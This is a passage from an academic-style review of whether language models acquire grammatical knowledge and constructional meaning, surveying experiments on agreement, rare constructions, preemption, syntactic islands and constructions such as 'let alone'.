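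They accept this, and do not claim that grounded models understand language. They point out that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what referential grounding is worth if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it removes an objection. If text-trained models can have states that refer, their lack of direct contact with the world cannot by itself show that they don't understand. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

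### Images, robots and tools

Few leading models are still limited to text. Bender and Koller anticipated this change in another thought experiment, in which a model is trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The model would have no way to answer a question such as *How many dogs in the picture are jumping?* Captions provide that connection, and Bender and Koller accept that a model trained on captioned images could learn meaning, to the extent that the added data reflect what people intend to communicate. Their argument from form does not apply to such models.

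Coelho Mollo and Millière think images matter less than this suggests. The model CLIP was rewarded in training for matching photographs with their captions, and they doubt that this gave its states the function of tracking the world. Other systems attach an image processor to a language model whose parameters stay fixed, so the language model gains no reference beyond what it already had. The same goes for SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks spoken instructions into steps, because the robot's successes and failures never change the language model.

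Their scepticism about CLIP is hard to reconcile with their own argument about prediction. If tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves in Othello, tracking what is in a photograph should be an efficient way to match it to a caption. Whatever the right theory of reference, images make a large difference to its practical side, recognising what a word applies to. A system that can sort pictures of coconuts from pictures of mangoes has an ability that the octopus lacked.

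In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, language and movements together. Training preserves internal states that help the robot act successfully, so success depends on what happens in the physical world. In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how this differs from an industrial controller, whose settings engineers also choose because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière may have to accept that such a controller represents something, if only temperature or speed, which would be another reason to distinguish representation from understanding.

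Tools change the Java test as well. A model that can run a program and read the output has the information that Bender and Koller withheld. If it only does so while answering a question, its parameters stay the same. But developers can also run the model's code during training and reward the model when the code passes its tests. Whether the code works doesn't depend on what a human judge believes, so this training avoids the problem of judges who share a mistake, though only for things a computer can check.

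Systems that combine a language model with memory, search and other programs also make it harder to say what does the representing. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the underlying model, a planning component or the whole process over time, and suggest that different parts may acquire their content in different ways. They also consider it a serious possibility that a model's internal states have content that does not match human concepts. Training rewards a model for tracking whatever distinctions help it predict text or earn approval, and these may differ from the distinctions people make. A model's internal state for *dog* could then refer to something real, but not to exactly the animals that English speakers call dogs.

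## How prediction training produces grammatical knowledge

Grammar is easier to test in a language model than reference is. A model assigns a probability to any string of words, so researchers can compare the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But a probable string need not be grammatical. Noam Chomsky made this point in 1957 with two nonsensical strings, the grammatical *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* and the ungrammatical *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*. He assumed that neither had ever occurred in English and concluded that any statistical model would treat them as equally remote from the language.

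Modern models do distinguish between grammatical and ungrammatical strings, but they don't always give the grammatical one a higher probability. In an example from Futrell and Mahowald, GPT-2 gives *Snails died the old* a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and *The ancient crustaceans expired* a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because the grammatical one uses rarer words. Length and plausibility also affect a string's probability. These factors affect people's reading times and grammaticality judgments too, so linguists were used to separating their effects from those of grammar long before language models existed.

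### Minimal pairs

They do it with minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one controlled respect. A researcher gives the model the words *The keys to the cabinet* and compares the probabilities of two continuations:

p(*are* | *The keys to the cabinet*) and p(*is* | *The keys to the cabinet*)

The context is identical, so rare words or an odd topic cannot explain the difference. A model that only counts sequences of up to four words cannot choose the right verb, because *keys* is too far away, and models that count longer sequences fail when the phrase in between is longer. A model might still favour *are* whatever the subject, so researchers also test singular subjects, which gives four combinations of subject and verb.

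In results that Futrell and Mahowald reproduce, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability after every plural subject and 79% of singular ones. People get about 85% right on this task. A second comparison removed the effect of any general preference for one verb by testing whether GPT-2 gave the same verb a higher probability after a subject that agreed with it than after one that didn't. It did so every time for *is* and 95% of the time for *are*.

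A model can score well on minimal pairs without knowing much grammar. A simple model that counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of such pairs, because BLiMP does not control for how common the sequences are. One remedy is to control the training text. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which every verb stood right next to its subject. Such text fits equally well with a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. When tested on phrases like *The key to the cabinets*, where the rules conflict, the models preferred *is*, as English speakers do, so they had learned something about sentence structure that the training text did not require.

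### Finding constructions in a model

Every theory of grammar recognises agreement as a rule. Construction grammarians wanted to know whether models had also learned the patterns that their own theory describes. CxGBERT, an early study of this question by Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues (2020), tested BERT's sensitivity to constructions and concluded that the model had access to a good deal of information about them.

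A later experiment required no extra training of the model. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and looked only at the probabilities it gave to hidden words. They treated the model as a record of how English words are distributed, without claiming that it learns as a person does. Their hardest case was a set of three constructions that look almost the same:

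| Example | What causes what |
|---|---|
| *I was so certain that I saw you* | neither part causes the other |
| *I was so happy that I was freed* | being freed causes the happiness |
| *It was so big that it fell over* | the size causes the fall |

*Very* could replace *so* in the first two sentences, but only *so* works in the third. Rozner and colleagues hid the word *so* in 277 sentences and measured how strongly RoBERTa predicted it from the rest of each sentence. A probability cut-off of 0.78 separated the third construction from the other two in 98.2% of the sentences. They had corrected or discounted six sentences that the method appeared to misclassify, and without those changes the figure would have been about 96%. Earlier classifiers trained on the internal states of larger models did considerably worse.

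The same team also measured how much hiding one word changed RoBERTa's prediction for another. In *I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom*, *so* belongs with the second *that*, because the excitement led to the telling. By this measure, RoBERTa linked *so* to the correct *that* in all 31 sentences of this kind, including one with five clauses beginning with *that*.

Rozner and colleagues think such patterns are only part of what a learner needs. Words can be predictable for reasons that have little to do with the construction. *Nuts and bolts* is a familiar phrase even when it refers to actual nuts and bolts, and predictability alone was only moderately good at distinguishing figurative idioms from literal uses. The *at* in *He kicked at the ball*, by contrast, was hard to predict because many other words would fit. RoBERTa was trained on far more text than any person reads, so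 the experiment shows that English text contains the information, but not how little text would be enough to find it.

### Learning a construction without its examples

A model trained on a huge amount of text may simply have memorized the constructions in it. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested this by removing the article-adjective-numeral-noun construction, as in *a beautiful five days*, from the training text. This construction is unusual because *a* normally goes with a singular noun and the adjective normally follows the number, as in *five beautiful days*.

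Memorized examples could help a model with this construction to varying degrees. A model that had stored *a beautiful five days in Texas* might not recognize *a beautiful four days in Texas* as acceptable. One that had learned to vary the number and the place might still not accept *an astonishing 200 pages*. English speakers also know that *a blue five pencils* is wrong, because *blue* describes each pencil separately, not the five as a group.

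Misra and Mahowald trained small models from scratch on 100 million words, roughly the amount a person might hear while growing up. The text contained 2,448 examples of the construction that they could detect, in about 0.02% of its utterances. For the test they used 2,027 new sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. The model had to score each phrase above four damaged versions of it:

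- *a five beautiful days*
- *beautiful five days*
- *a five days*
- *a beautiful days*

Raw probability would have brought back the problem of the crustaceans, so they used a score that corrects for word frequency and length. For a phrase of n tokens it is:

score = (1/n) × [log p(phrase | preceding words) − log p(phrase from word frequencies alone)]

The second term is the probability the phrase would have if each word occurred independently at its usual rate. Subtracting it keeps rare words from lowering a phrase's score.

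Models trained on the full text got about 70% of the items right, and models trained with all the detected examples removed still got 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. Ranking the five phrases at random would put the right one first 20% of the time, which is arguably the fairer baseline, but 47% is well above both. Models that only counted sequences of two or four words scored zero.

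The search for examples could have missed some, and those few might have taught the model the construction. To check, Misra and Mahowald planted 300 examples of a scrambled pattern in the text, more than the number of real examples they thought they could have missed, and the results hardly changed. They also replaced every real example with a scrambled phrase like *ninety whopping a pages*. Models trained on that text got about 43% right on the English pattern, which they had never seen, but only 37% on the scrambled one. Something else in English evidently helped with the real construction but not the scrambled one.

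Removing more sentences from the training data showed where some of this knowledge came from. English speakers often treat a quantity as a single thing, as in *a few days* or *six months is a long time*. When Misra and Mahowald also removed sentences like these, the unseen construction became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing phrases like *the usual forty dollars fine* made almost no difference, although they look more like the unseen construction. The models also learned from the fact that adjectives follow *a* or *an* about 15 times as often as numbers do. Evening out those frequencies lowered the models' scores, but it also lowered the scores of models that count four-word sequences, so that part of the knowledge may be fairly shallow. Removing the same amount of unrelated text had much less effect.

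The experiment also bears on Goldberg's claim that varied experience lets a speaker extend a pattern more freely. Misra and Mahowald divided the examples into two halves, one with a wide range of words in the construction's slots and one with a narrow range. Models trained on the varied half generally gave higher scores to new instances, although variety in the number slot made little difference.

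This is good evidence that prediction training can produce grammatical generalisation, at least for one English construction. The models without examples still failed on more than half of the items, so direct experience mattered as well. Even these models gave low scores to phrases like *blue five pencils*, but the test measured only knowledge of form. Tests of constructional meaning would be needed to show whether the models could interpret the construction.

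### Learning what not to say

People must also learn which patterns not to extend. English speakers say both *the water boiled* and *Dad boiled the water*, but although they say *the baby laughed*, they do not say *Mom laughed the baby*. Children do sometimes produce sentences like that, and they stop without their parents systematically correcting them. Construction grammarians offer two explanations:

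- **Statistical preemption.** A child keeps hearing *Mom made the baby laugh* in situations where *Mom laughed the baby* would have served, and infers that the second is not what people say.
- **Entrenchment.** Every use of *laugh* counts, including *the baby laughed*. The more often a child hears the verb without an object, the odder it sounds with one.

Preemption requires the learner to notice that two forms would express the same meaning. Preemption and entrenchment are hard to separate in people, because any sentence that is evidence for preemption is also evidence for entrenchment, and nobody has a full record of what a particular child has heard.

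With a model, researchers can control the record. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, studied verbs like *donate*, which English speakers use in *donated the books to the library* but not in *donated the library the books*. Their measure was surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is also the quantity that prediction training reduces:

gap = surprisal of the unconventional sentence − surprisal of the conventional one

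Across 14 models, the gap was largest for verbs that strongly favour one form. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it averaged 2.41 bits per word for these verbs and 0.33 for verbs like *give* that allow both. Across verbs, the size of the gap correlated with people's preferences at 0.79. The gap was also much larger for verbs with one dominant competing form than for equally frequent verbs without one, as preemption predicts.

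Guo and colleagues then further trained a small version of GPT-2 on 5,000 sentences in which they had changed the proportions of ten verbs.

| Further training | Average change in the gap, in bits |
|---|---|
| Three times as many conventional forms | +0.73 |
| Equal numbers of both forms | −0.43 |
| Three times as many unconventional forms | −0.29 |
| Other verbs, in balanced proportions | +0.03 |

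They regard the difference between +0.73 and −0.29 as a sign of preemption, since the theory says established forms are especially able to block their rivals. They also admit that GPT-2's original training text, in which conventional forms already dominated, could partly explain the difference.

Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) raise a more damaging objection in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. The measure is the gap in surprisal between the unconventional and conventional sentences, so training a model on conventional sentences can widen the gap just by making those sentences more probable. Suppose the unconventional sentence has a surprisal of 6 and the conventional one 5. If training lowers the conventional sentence's surprisal to 4.3, the gap grows from 1 to 1.7, but the unconventional sentence is as probable as before.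 Wang and colleagues also point out that GPT-2 had formed its preferences before the experiment began, so further training cannot show how it acquired them. The objection does not change the match with human preferences, which are also preferences between two forms, but the cause of the model's preferences remains unclear.

Wang and colleagues instead trained models from scratch on transcripts of conversations between children and their caregivers, about 26 million words in all. They studied six verbs, including *laugh*, *cry* and *sneeze*, and measured only the surprisal of ungrammatical sentences such as *Tommy laughed me*. For each verb they made two versions of the text. The first lacked every sentence like *Tommy made me laugh*, and the second kept those but lacked an equal number of other sentences with the verb. If preemption were at work, models trained on the first version should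 have given *Tommy laughed me* a higher probability than models trained on the second, because the first version lacked the competing construction.

For most of the verbs it became less probable. The models seemed to treat *made me laugh* as evidence for *laughed me*. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because many English verbs allow both patterns, as in *She boiled the water* and *She got the water to boil*. A model that has learned how closely the patterns are related may extend one to the other without learning that they compete. The training records fit this explanation. When a model trained on a sentence like *Tommy made me laugh*, the probabilities it assigned to new sentences of both types tended to rise or fall together.

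Removing the competing pattern for every verb at once did have a weak effect in the direction preemption predicts. The verb-by-verb result is also inconclusive. *Smile* occurred in the competing pattern only 15 times, so there was little to remove. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary word forms instead of verb stems, the effect for *smile* and *sneeze* was reversed. Larger models or more text might produce different results.

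Experiments with invented words support the same conclusion. English speakers avoid *the asleep cat*, and they are also less likely to put a new adjective before the noun if it resembles *asleep*. In an earlier study, people put familiar adjectives of this type before the noun 20% of the time, against 78% for other adjectives. For invented ones, the figures were 62% and 88%. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* reports a similar test on models. With familiar words, GPT-5.4 put the *asleep* type before the noun 22.5% of the time and other adjectives 95%, a sharper contrast than people showed. But with invented words, it did so 75% of the time for those resembling *asleep*, such as *asneld*, and 65% for others, such as *blelming*. None of the models came close to the human contrast for invented words, although when asked directly they could identify almost perfectly which ones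 belonged with *asleep*. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because people produced sentences while most of the models chose between two, but this difference is unlikely to explain why the contrast vanished only for invented words.

The paper's explanation is that prediction training gives no direct signal about what speakers avoid. This is true in the sense that the signal doesn't indicate when a speaker wanted to express a certain meaning and passed over one way of doing it. But training does discourage forms that never appear, because raising the probability of the token that occurred lowers the probability of all others. A model can therefore learn from frequency alone that *asleep* rarely comes before a noun. To apply this to *asneld*, it would have to treat that rarity as a fact about a class of words, and so far there is little evidence that models do this.

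### Constructions and rules

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that many tests count models as failing when they miss a standard that people do not meet either. They define a rule as a generalisation with variables that, as in algebra, can be filled by any word of the right category, regardless of frequency, similarity or context. A learner who knows that *blonky* is an adjective and *gravimin* is a noun could use such a rule to infer that a blonky gravimin is a gravimin that is blonky.

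Natural language often departs from such rules, even in simple phrases. Green tea is more yellow than green, and a green card gives its holder a path to citizenship, whatever its colour. Weissweiler and colleagues discuss in more detail the construction *X is the new Y*, which is productive, so speakers can use it to form new sentences that others understand, such as *Semiconductor chips are the new oil*. But X must have the cultural role that Y used to have, so *Orange is the new oil* makes little sense. *Orange is the new black* also doesn't mean the same as *Black is the old orange*, although it would if the pattern were a formula. On their view, speakers know many such patterns, each with its own restrictions, and a fully abstract rule is at most a limiting case.

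Some apparent failures of models may result from how they were tested. Researchers compared models' answers with fixed labels, grammatical or ungrammatical, and reported that the models did badly. Others compared the models' probabilities with graded judgments from the people in that study and found a strong positive correlation. Weissweiler and colleagues recommend rating sentences on a scale, varying the context, and using natural sentences rather than templates filled with random words. They also warn against instructions that determine the result. For example, people who are told to interpret *red X* as "X that is red" can do so, but this reveals little about how they understand *red hair*.

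This argument could be used to excuse every mistake a model makes, so it needs evidence that people depart from the supposed rule in the same way. Such evidence is easy to find for *X is the new Y*. For *the asneld cat*, however, people generalise and models do not, and calling the pattern a construction instead of a rule does not remove that difference.

Fair tests must also avoid crediting models with too much. Dunn and Eida object that models report constructions that people do not have. If so, a model's success in identifying real constructions is weak evidence unless it also rejects false ones. Using a model's probabilities instead of a chatbot's statements about grammar partly addresses this objection. In their reply to commentators, Futrell and Mahowald point out that a model may use different internal processes to answer a question about a sentence and to produce one. They mention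 a test in which a model must judge whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is grammatical, given that *glart* means both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing. Though they are professional linguists, they were not sure themselves. Probabilities do not fully answer Dunn and Eida, however, because Misra and Mahowald's models partly learned *ninety whopping a pages* when the text contained it. Researchers therefore have to study English speakers to find out whether they share a pattern that a model has learned from its text.

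### Syntactic islands

Generative linguists object more specifically that some restrictions are too general for a collection of separate constructions to explain. Their favourite examples are islands, parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. English speakers can ask *What do humans need?* and *What did the engineers claim that humans need?*, where *what* stands for the thing needed. But they cannot ask *What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?* The noun phrase beginning with *the claim* is an island.

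The linguists Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, stress that the restriction is not confined to questions. It also excludes these sentences:

- *It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need.*
- *Syntax, engineers ignore the claim that humans need.*
- *Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need.*

The sentences have different functions and look different, but they are unacceptable in the same way. Related restrictions appear in languages as distant as Irish and Mandarin. Generative linguists explain this by saying that the sentences share an abstract structure that learners are born ready to use. Lidz and Howitt argue that a learner without this innate readiness would need either enough evidence about each construction separately or some way to tell from surface patterns that the constructions belong together.

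Language models learn something about islands in questions, though Lidz and Howitt say the models' behaviour is less robust than people's. In a more telling experiment from 2024, Howitt and other colleagues gave a model extra training on grammatical sentences of the type *It was syntax that the humans needed*. The model was then sensitive to islands in sentences of that type, but lost its sensitivity to them in the *easy* type. Practising one type should not make a person worse at the other if they have grasped a single restriction behind both.

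One reply is that models share more structure across these constructions than such behaviour suggests. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald altered the internal states of models and found that the models used some of the same mechanisms for several constructions of this family. Lidz and Howitt answer that the shared mechanisms cover constructions that look alike anyway. In a second reply, from construction grammar, Cuneo and Goldberg explain islands by the communicative functions of the constructions. Constructions with similar functions could then have similar restrictions without any innate syntax. Lidz and Howitt think the affected constructions have too many different uses for this explanation to work.

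Current evidence favors Lidz and Howitt's position on models. Learning islands in one construction is impressive for a system that only predicts text, but the thing to explain was the unity of the pattern across constructions, which models seem to capture only in part. This limitation of current models and their training does not show that a human learner must have the restriction built in.

Lidz and Howitt also object that language models reveal little about how knowledge grows. Children work out which participants a verb takes at 15 or 16 months and master more distant relations in questions a few months later, and explicit theories can explain why the steps come in that order. But Wang and colleagues followed their models through training, so a kind of developmental study is possible with models. Training steps don't correspond to months of childhood, though, so whether models and children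 learn in the same order has to be checked.

### Beyond string statistics

Futrell and Mahowald accept more of this criticism than their opponents sometimes suggest. They write that models' analyses of sentences can be wrong, that models do not always generalise as people do, and that linguistic theory still gives the best description of what speakers know. They reject both the view that models make linguistics obsolete and the view that models are as irrelevant to language as submarines are to the study of fish. In their view, models demonstrate that a system can acquire graded, structured knowledge of language from use. Some critics are not convinced by this middle position. The linguists Jeffrey Heinz and Jon Rawski accuse Futrell and Mahowald of admitting that apparent successes may rest on shortcuts and still declaring that models have learned "the real thing".

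Futrell and Mahowald reply mainly to an inference they call the String Statistics Strawman. It holds that language has a hierarchical structure, that models learn statistics from strings of words, and that Chomsky showed in 1957 that string statistics could not capture grammar, so models cannot have learned it. Futrell and Mahowald object to the last step because Chomsky's argument was about models that tracked short sequences, and because what a system learns from need not limit what it can represent. Children learn language from a stream of sound, but no one concludes that they know only about sounds. Probability is also compatible with hierarchical structure, since linguists have long worked with grammars that have both.

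This argument is correct, but it only removes a reason for thinking that models could not learn grammar. Experiments have to show what the models have learned. The agreement and *beautiful five days* experiments support Futrell and Mahowald, while the results on preemption and islands show where the learning falls short.

A learner also needs to prefer some generalisations over others, because any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many grammars. Generative linguists have usually looked for strict limits on the grammars a child can consider. Futrell and Mahowald think that language models make softer preferences more plausible, such as one for simple patterns or for relations between nearby words. They cite Kallini and colleagues, who trained models on versions of English altered to follow rules that no human language is thought to have. Every altered version was harder for the models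 to learn than English. Such preferences could be innate in people, and some might be specific to language, so the success of models does not refute innateness as such.

It also does not settle which theory of grammar is right. In a commentary, the computational linguist Tom McCoy suggests that models may succeed because they have learned the structures that generative theories describe. Futrell and Mahowald would welcome that discovery, but for now they give more credit to usage-based theories, whose supporters expected learning from distributions to work. Misra and Mahowald are also careful not to tie their own experiment to one theory. A model that learns *a beautiful five days* from *a few days* may have linked two constructions in a network, as Goldberg would say, but the result is also compatible with theories in which rare structures derive from common ones.

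## Tests of whether models grasp what constructions mean

A construction has a meaning as well as a form, and knowing that English allows *a beautiful five days* is knowledge only of form. Constructions are a hard test of meaning because the pattern adds meaning that its words do not. A model that has learned only which words tend to occur together should therefore fail.

*Max couldn't lift the red box, let alone the blue box* implies that the blue box is heavier, although none of its words refers to weight. The linguists Charles Fillmore, Paul Kay and Mary Catherine O'Connor analysed *let alone* in 1988. On their account, a listener reaches this conclusion as follows:

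1. *Let alone* joins two phrases and contrasts them, in this case the two boxes.
2. It places both on a scale. The sentence is about lifting, so the scale is weight.
3. The second phrase ranks higher on the scale than the first.
4. The blue box is therefore heavier.

Word association doesn't help a model infer which box is heavier, because blue boxes are not usually heavier than red ones, and *let* and *alone* elsewhere relate to permission and solitude. Replacing *let alone* with *or* removes the implication about which box is heavier.

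World knowledge often makes ordinary sentences easier to interpret. Anyone who knows what boulders and pebbles are can tell which is heavier without understanding *let alone*, so *I couldn't lift a pebble, let alone a boulder* is a poor test of whether a reader understood the construction. Researchers have to remove such clues or measure what the construction adds to them.

### Form without meaning in early models

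In *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough test of whether models grasp both the form and the meaning of a construction. They studied *the X-er, the Y-er*, which linguists call the comparative correlative, in eight versions of BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, DeBERTa. To see whether the models recognised the form, they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to separate phrases such as *The harder the two cats fight* from *The harder two fight the cats*, which uses the same words but, on its natural reading, is not an example of the construction. The classifier did this easily for all three families of models. On more varied sentences from the web, it was right at least 80% of the time from the models' middle layers onward.

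The test of meaning used short passages that required the models to make an inference. A passage might state that the stronger you are, the faster you are, and that the weaker you are, the slower you are. It then states that Terry is stronger than John and leaves a gap for the word that compares Terry's speed with John's. A model that understands the construction should give *faster* a higher probability than *slower*.

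No model reliably chose the right adjective to fill the gap. Scores ranged from 37% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The two versions of BERT were right about 37% of the time when the wrong adjective was nearer the gap and about 66% when the right one was, so they were largely repeating the nearer word. When Weissweiler and colleagues reversed the rule, so that stronger people were slower, one version of DeBERTa still preferred the same adjective in almost every case.

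They tried to correct for such preferences by dividing each adjective's probability by its probability in similar passages without the relevant information. They concluded that the models still did not perform clearly above chance, but this seems too pessimistic about the larger version of RoBERTa. With one of the corrections, it got about 70% right under the original rule and 69% under the reversed one. An association between strength and speed cannot explain both results. But the model may just have copied the adjective that followed *stronger* earlier in the passage, which would not require understanding that one quantity changes with the other.

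In their handbook chapter, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues criticise the study because its artificial sentences differ greatly from real ones, nobody checked whether people could understand them, and the models were small. They cite research that found that reasoning emerged at around 80 billion parameters, more than 50 times the size of the largest DeBERTa. But their examples of odd sentences, such as one about how "the harder and longer the three cats throw", come from the test of form. The passages about Terry and John are stilted but easy to follow, so the criticism of the sentences does little to explain the models' failure on the test of meaning. The criticism of the models' size has held up better, although models with far fewer than 80 billion parameters have since passed some tests of constructional meaning.

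### What caused what

The near-identical *so … that* sentences that RoBERTa separated so well had already served as a test of meaning. Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, collected 323 sentences from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether a sentence still followed if one removed the word *so*:

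- From *I was so happy that I was freed*, it follows that *I was happy that I was freed*. Being freed causes the happiness in both.
- From *I was so happy that I cried*, it does not follow that *I was happy that I cried*. The happiness causes the crying in the first, but the crying causes the happiness in the second.

The models scored about 90% on sentences where the inference holds and under 10% on those where it fails. They nearly always answered that the second sentence followed from the first, so even their correct answers are not evidence that they understood.

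Results were better when GPT-4 had to choose which part of the sentence caused the other. It was right 79% of the time for sentences like *so happy that I was freed* and 55% for those like *so happy that I cried*. But when Zhou and colleagues asked whether sentences like *I was so certain that I saw you* contained any causal relationship, all three models gave the correct answer, no, less than 20% of the time. Classifiers trained on internal representations of whole sentences distinguished the constructions better than classifiers that saw only which words were present. The models may therefore have encoded causal information that they did not use in their answers.

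RoBERTa's success on the same kind of sentence is consistent with this. Predicting that only *so* fits a gap requires knowing which words the pattern allows, whereas GPT-4 had to work out what caused what.

### Patterns that look alike

In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models could interpret common constructions filled with unusual words. In a resultative, such as *He hammered the metal flat*, an action puts something into a new state. English speakers use resultatives most often with *make*, but they easily understand *I brushed my hair smooth*. Models read 435 pairs of sentences and had to say whether the first sentence in each pair supported or contradicted the second, such as *The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat*. The test covered eight constructions, including *let alone* and the comparative correlative.

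A second test of 99 pairs used sentences with the same grammatical form but a different meaning. *I bought the apples fresh* has the same sequence of subject, verb, object and adjective as *He hammered the metal flat*, but buying the apples did not make them fresh, whereas hammering made the metal flat. Linguists call the apples sentence a depictive because the adjective describes the object's state during the action. Likewise, *I use a mouse with my left hand* has the same form as *Samsung flooded the market with advertising*, but it does not mean that the hand goes into the mouse as the advertising goes into the market.

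| | Unusual words in a common construction | Same form, different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1 | 90% | 46% |
| People | 90% | 83% |

These scores are for models that were given no examples first. The figures for people are rates of agreement between annotators, some of whom wrote the study, so they may overstate how well ordinary speakers would do. The second test has only 99 items, so it cannot reliably rank models whose scores are a few points apart. The gap between people and models is too large for either problem to explain.

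*Beyond Memorization* attributes the errors to models applying the meaning of the more familiar construction to a rarer one with the same form. The resultative is strongly tied to particular verbs, whereas almost any verb can occur in a depictive, so a model has no typical depictive to generalise from. Some of the test items may also be stricter than they look. GPT-4o answered that *I bought the apples fresh* contradicts *The apples were completely fresh before I bought them*. That is wrong, but a careful reader might not say that one follows from the other either, because of the word *completely*.

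Further training on constructions hardly helped. In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) generated a large set of training examples for the same eight constructions. Training on them raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 57% to 66% on unusual words, but only from 33%, the score expected from guessing, to 39% on patterns with the same form and a different meaning. GPT-4o, which was given three examples in its prompt instead of further training, went from 64% to 65% on the harder test.

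Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface cues and do not acquire transferable knowledge of what constructions mean. This conclusion is less secure because the training data covered resultatives but not depictives. Training a model to interpret *flat* as the result of hammering does little to teach it to interpret *fresh* differently. A better test would train the model on both patterns and then use verbs it had not seen in either.

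### *Let alone* in human-scale models

A model can learn the form of a construction from about as many words as a child encounters growing up, without learning its meaning. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 97 million parameters on about 100 million words, in which *let alone* appeared fewer than 300 times. It then tested three restrictions on the construction. One is that *let alone* normally needs a negative, so *I could lift the red box, let alone the blue box* is odd, but the same sentence with *and* is fine. A model passed an item if breaking the restriction lowered its rating of the *let alone* sentence more than its rating of the *and* sentence, both in the original version and with the colours swapped. The models passed between 88% and 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

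As with *a beautiful five days*, the models did not need to see *let alone* in training to learn its restrictions. When Scivetti and colleagues removed all examples of *let alone* and three related expressions, *much less*, *never mind* and *not to mention*, the scores on the three restrictions remained between 92% and 98%. When they removed every sentence containing *let* or *alone*, two of the three scores fell close to zero. The researchers suggest that the models combined what they had learned about the two words elsewhere. But a model trained without a word has no useful representation of it, so the second removal would probably have impaired the models' handling of any phrase containing either word.

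The models failed the test of meaning. After *I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses*, they should have favoured a sentence saying that the black pair was more expensive. They again had to be right for both orders of the colours, so chance was 25%, but they scored 4.9%. If *let alone* slightly favours the same follow-up whichever pair comes first, a model gets one order right and the other wrong, and fails the item. This can push the score far below chance even if the models haven't learned the construction's meaning backwards. The differences in probability were close to zero, which suggests that the models were mostly insensitive to the scale.

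GPT-4.1 scored 94% on the same sentences, so the items were solvable. Besides its size and training data, it had the advantage of instructions that said it must understand the *let alone* construction and asked it to choose between two answers.

### Nine constructions

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) extended the method to nine constructions and to models of very different sizes. Each item pairs a sentence, such as *Gianna left Nancy with a receipt*, with a statement about who did what, such as *The one who provided the receipt is Gianna*. The model should give this statement a higher probability than one ending in *Nancy*. Some items swap the two names, and others use a statement about who received the receipt, so a model cannot succeed by always choosing the first name.

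Oba and Sugawara also tested people. A majority of three native speakers chose the intended answer on 96.65% of 896 items, including every item about the comparative correlative. Oba and Sugawara had modelled those items on the passages from the 2022 study, so people evidently find such inferences easy even in artificial sentences.

People did much worse on the construction in *She kicked at the ball*, which, unlike *She kicked the ball*, should leave open whether she hit it. The majority gave the intended answer only 68% of the time, so a model's low score on this construction is a poor measure of how far it falls short of a human speaker.

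Human-scale models performed near chance. GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly, while open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some. GPT-5's score may be somewhat inflated, because it also wrote the test sentences, and Oba and Sugawara kept only items whose answers a language model had confirmed. Still, the human results show that most of the items were sound.

Oba and Sugawara also followed two versions of an open model, OLMo 2, through training. By about 50 billion tokens, the models had reached roughly 80% on BLiMP, a collection of grammatical minimal pairs, and they improved very little after that. Their scores on constructional meaning kept rising until training ended, after four or five trillion tokens. They seemed to pass through a stage of using simple shortcuts. Their answers were close to random at first, then strongly favored certain names or positions,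 and these preferences weakened as accuracy rose.

### Meaning learned from prediction

The clearest positive result comes from Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*. They suspected that earlier tests using sentences about red and black sunglasses had underestimated the models' understanding. Red and black don't fall on an obvious scale, so a model that understands *let alone* in ordinary use might still fail to imagine a scale for an arbitrary pair of objects. They therefore used natural contrasts such as *I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one*, and tested *much less*, *never mind* and *not to mention* the same way.

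A model might know that huge rocks are harder to lift without understanding the construction. To separate the two, Scivetti and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred a correct follow-up to an incorrect one:

preference = surprisal of the incorrect follow-up − surprisal of the correct follow-up

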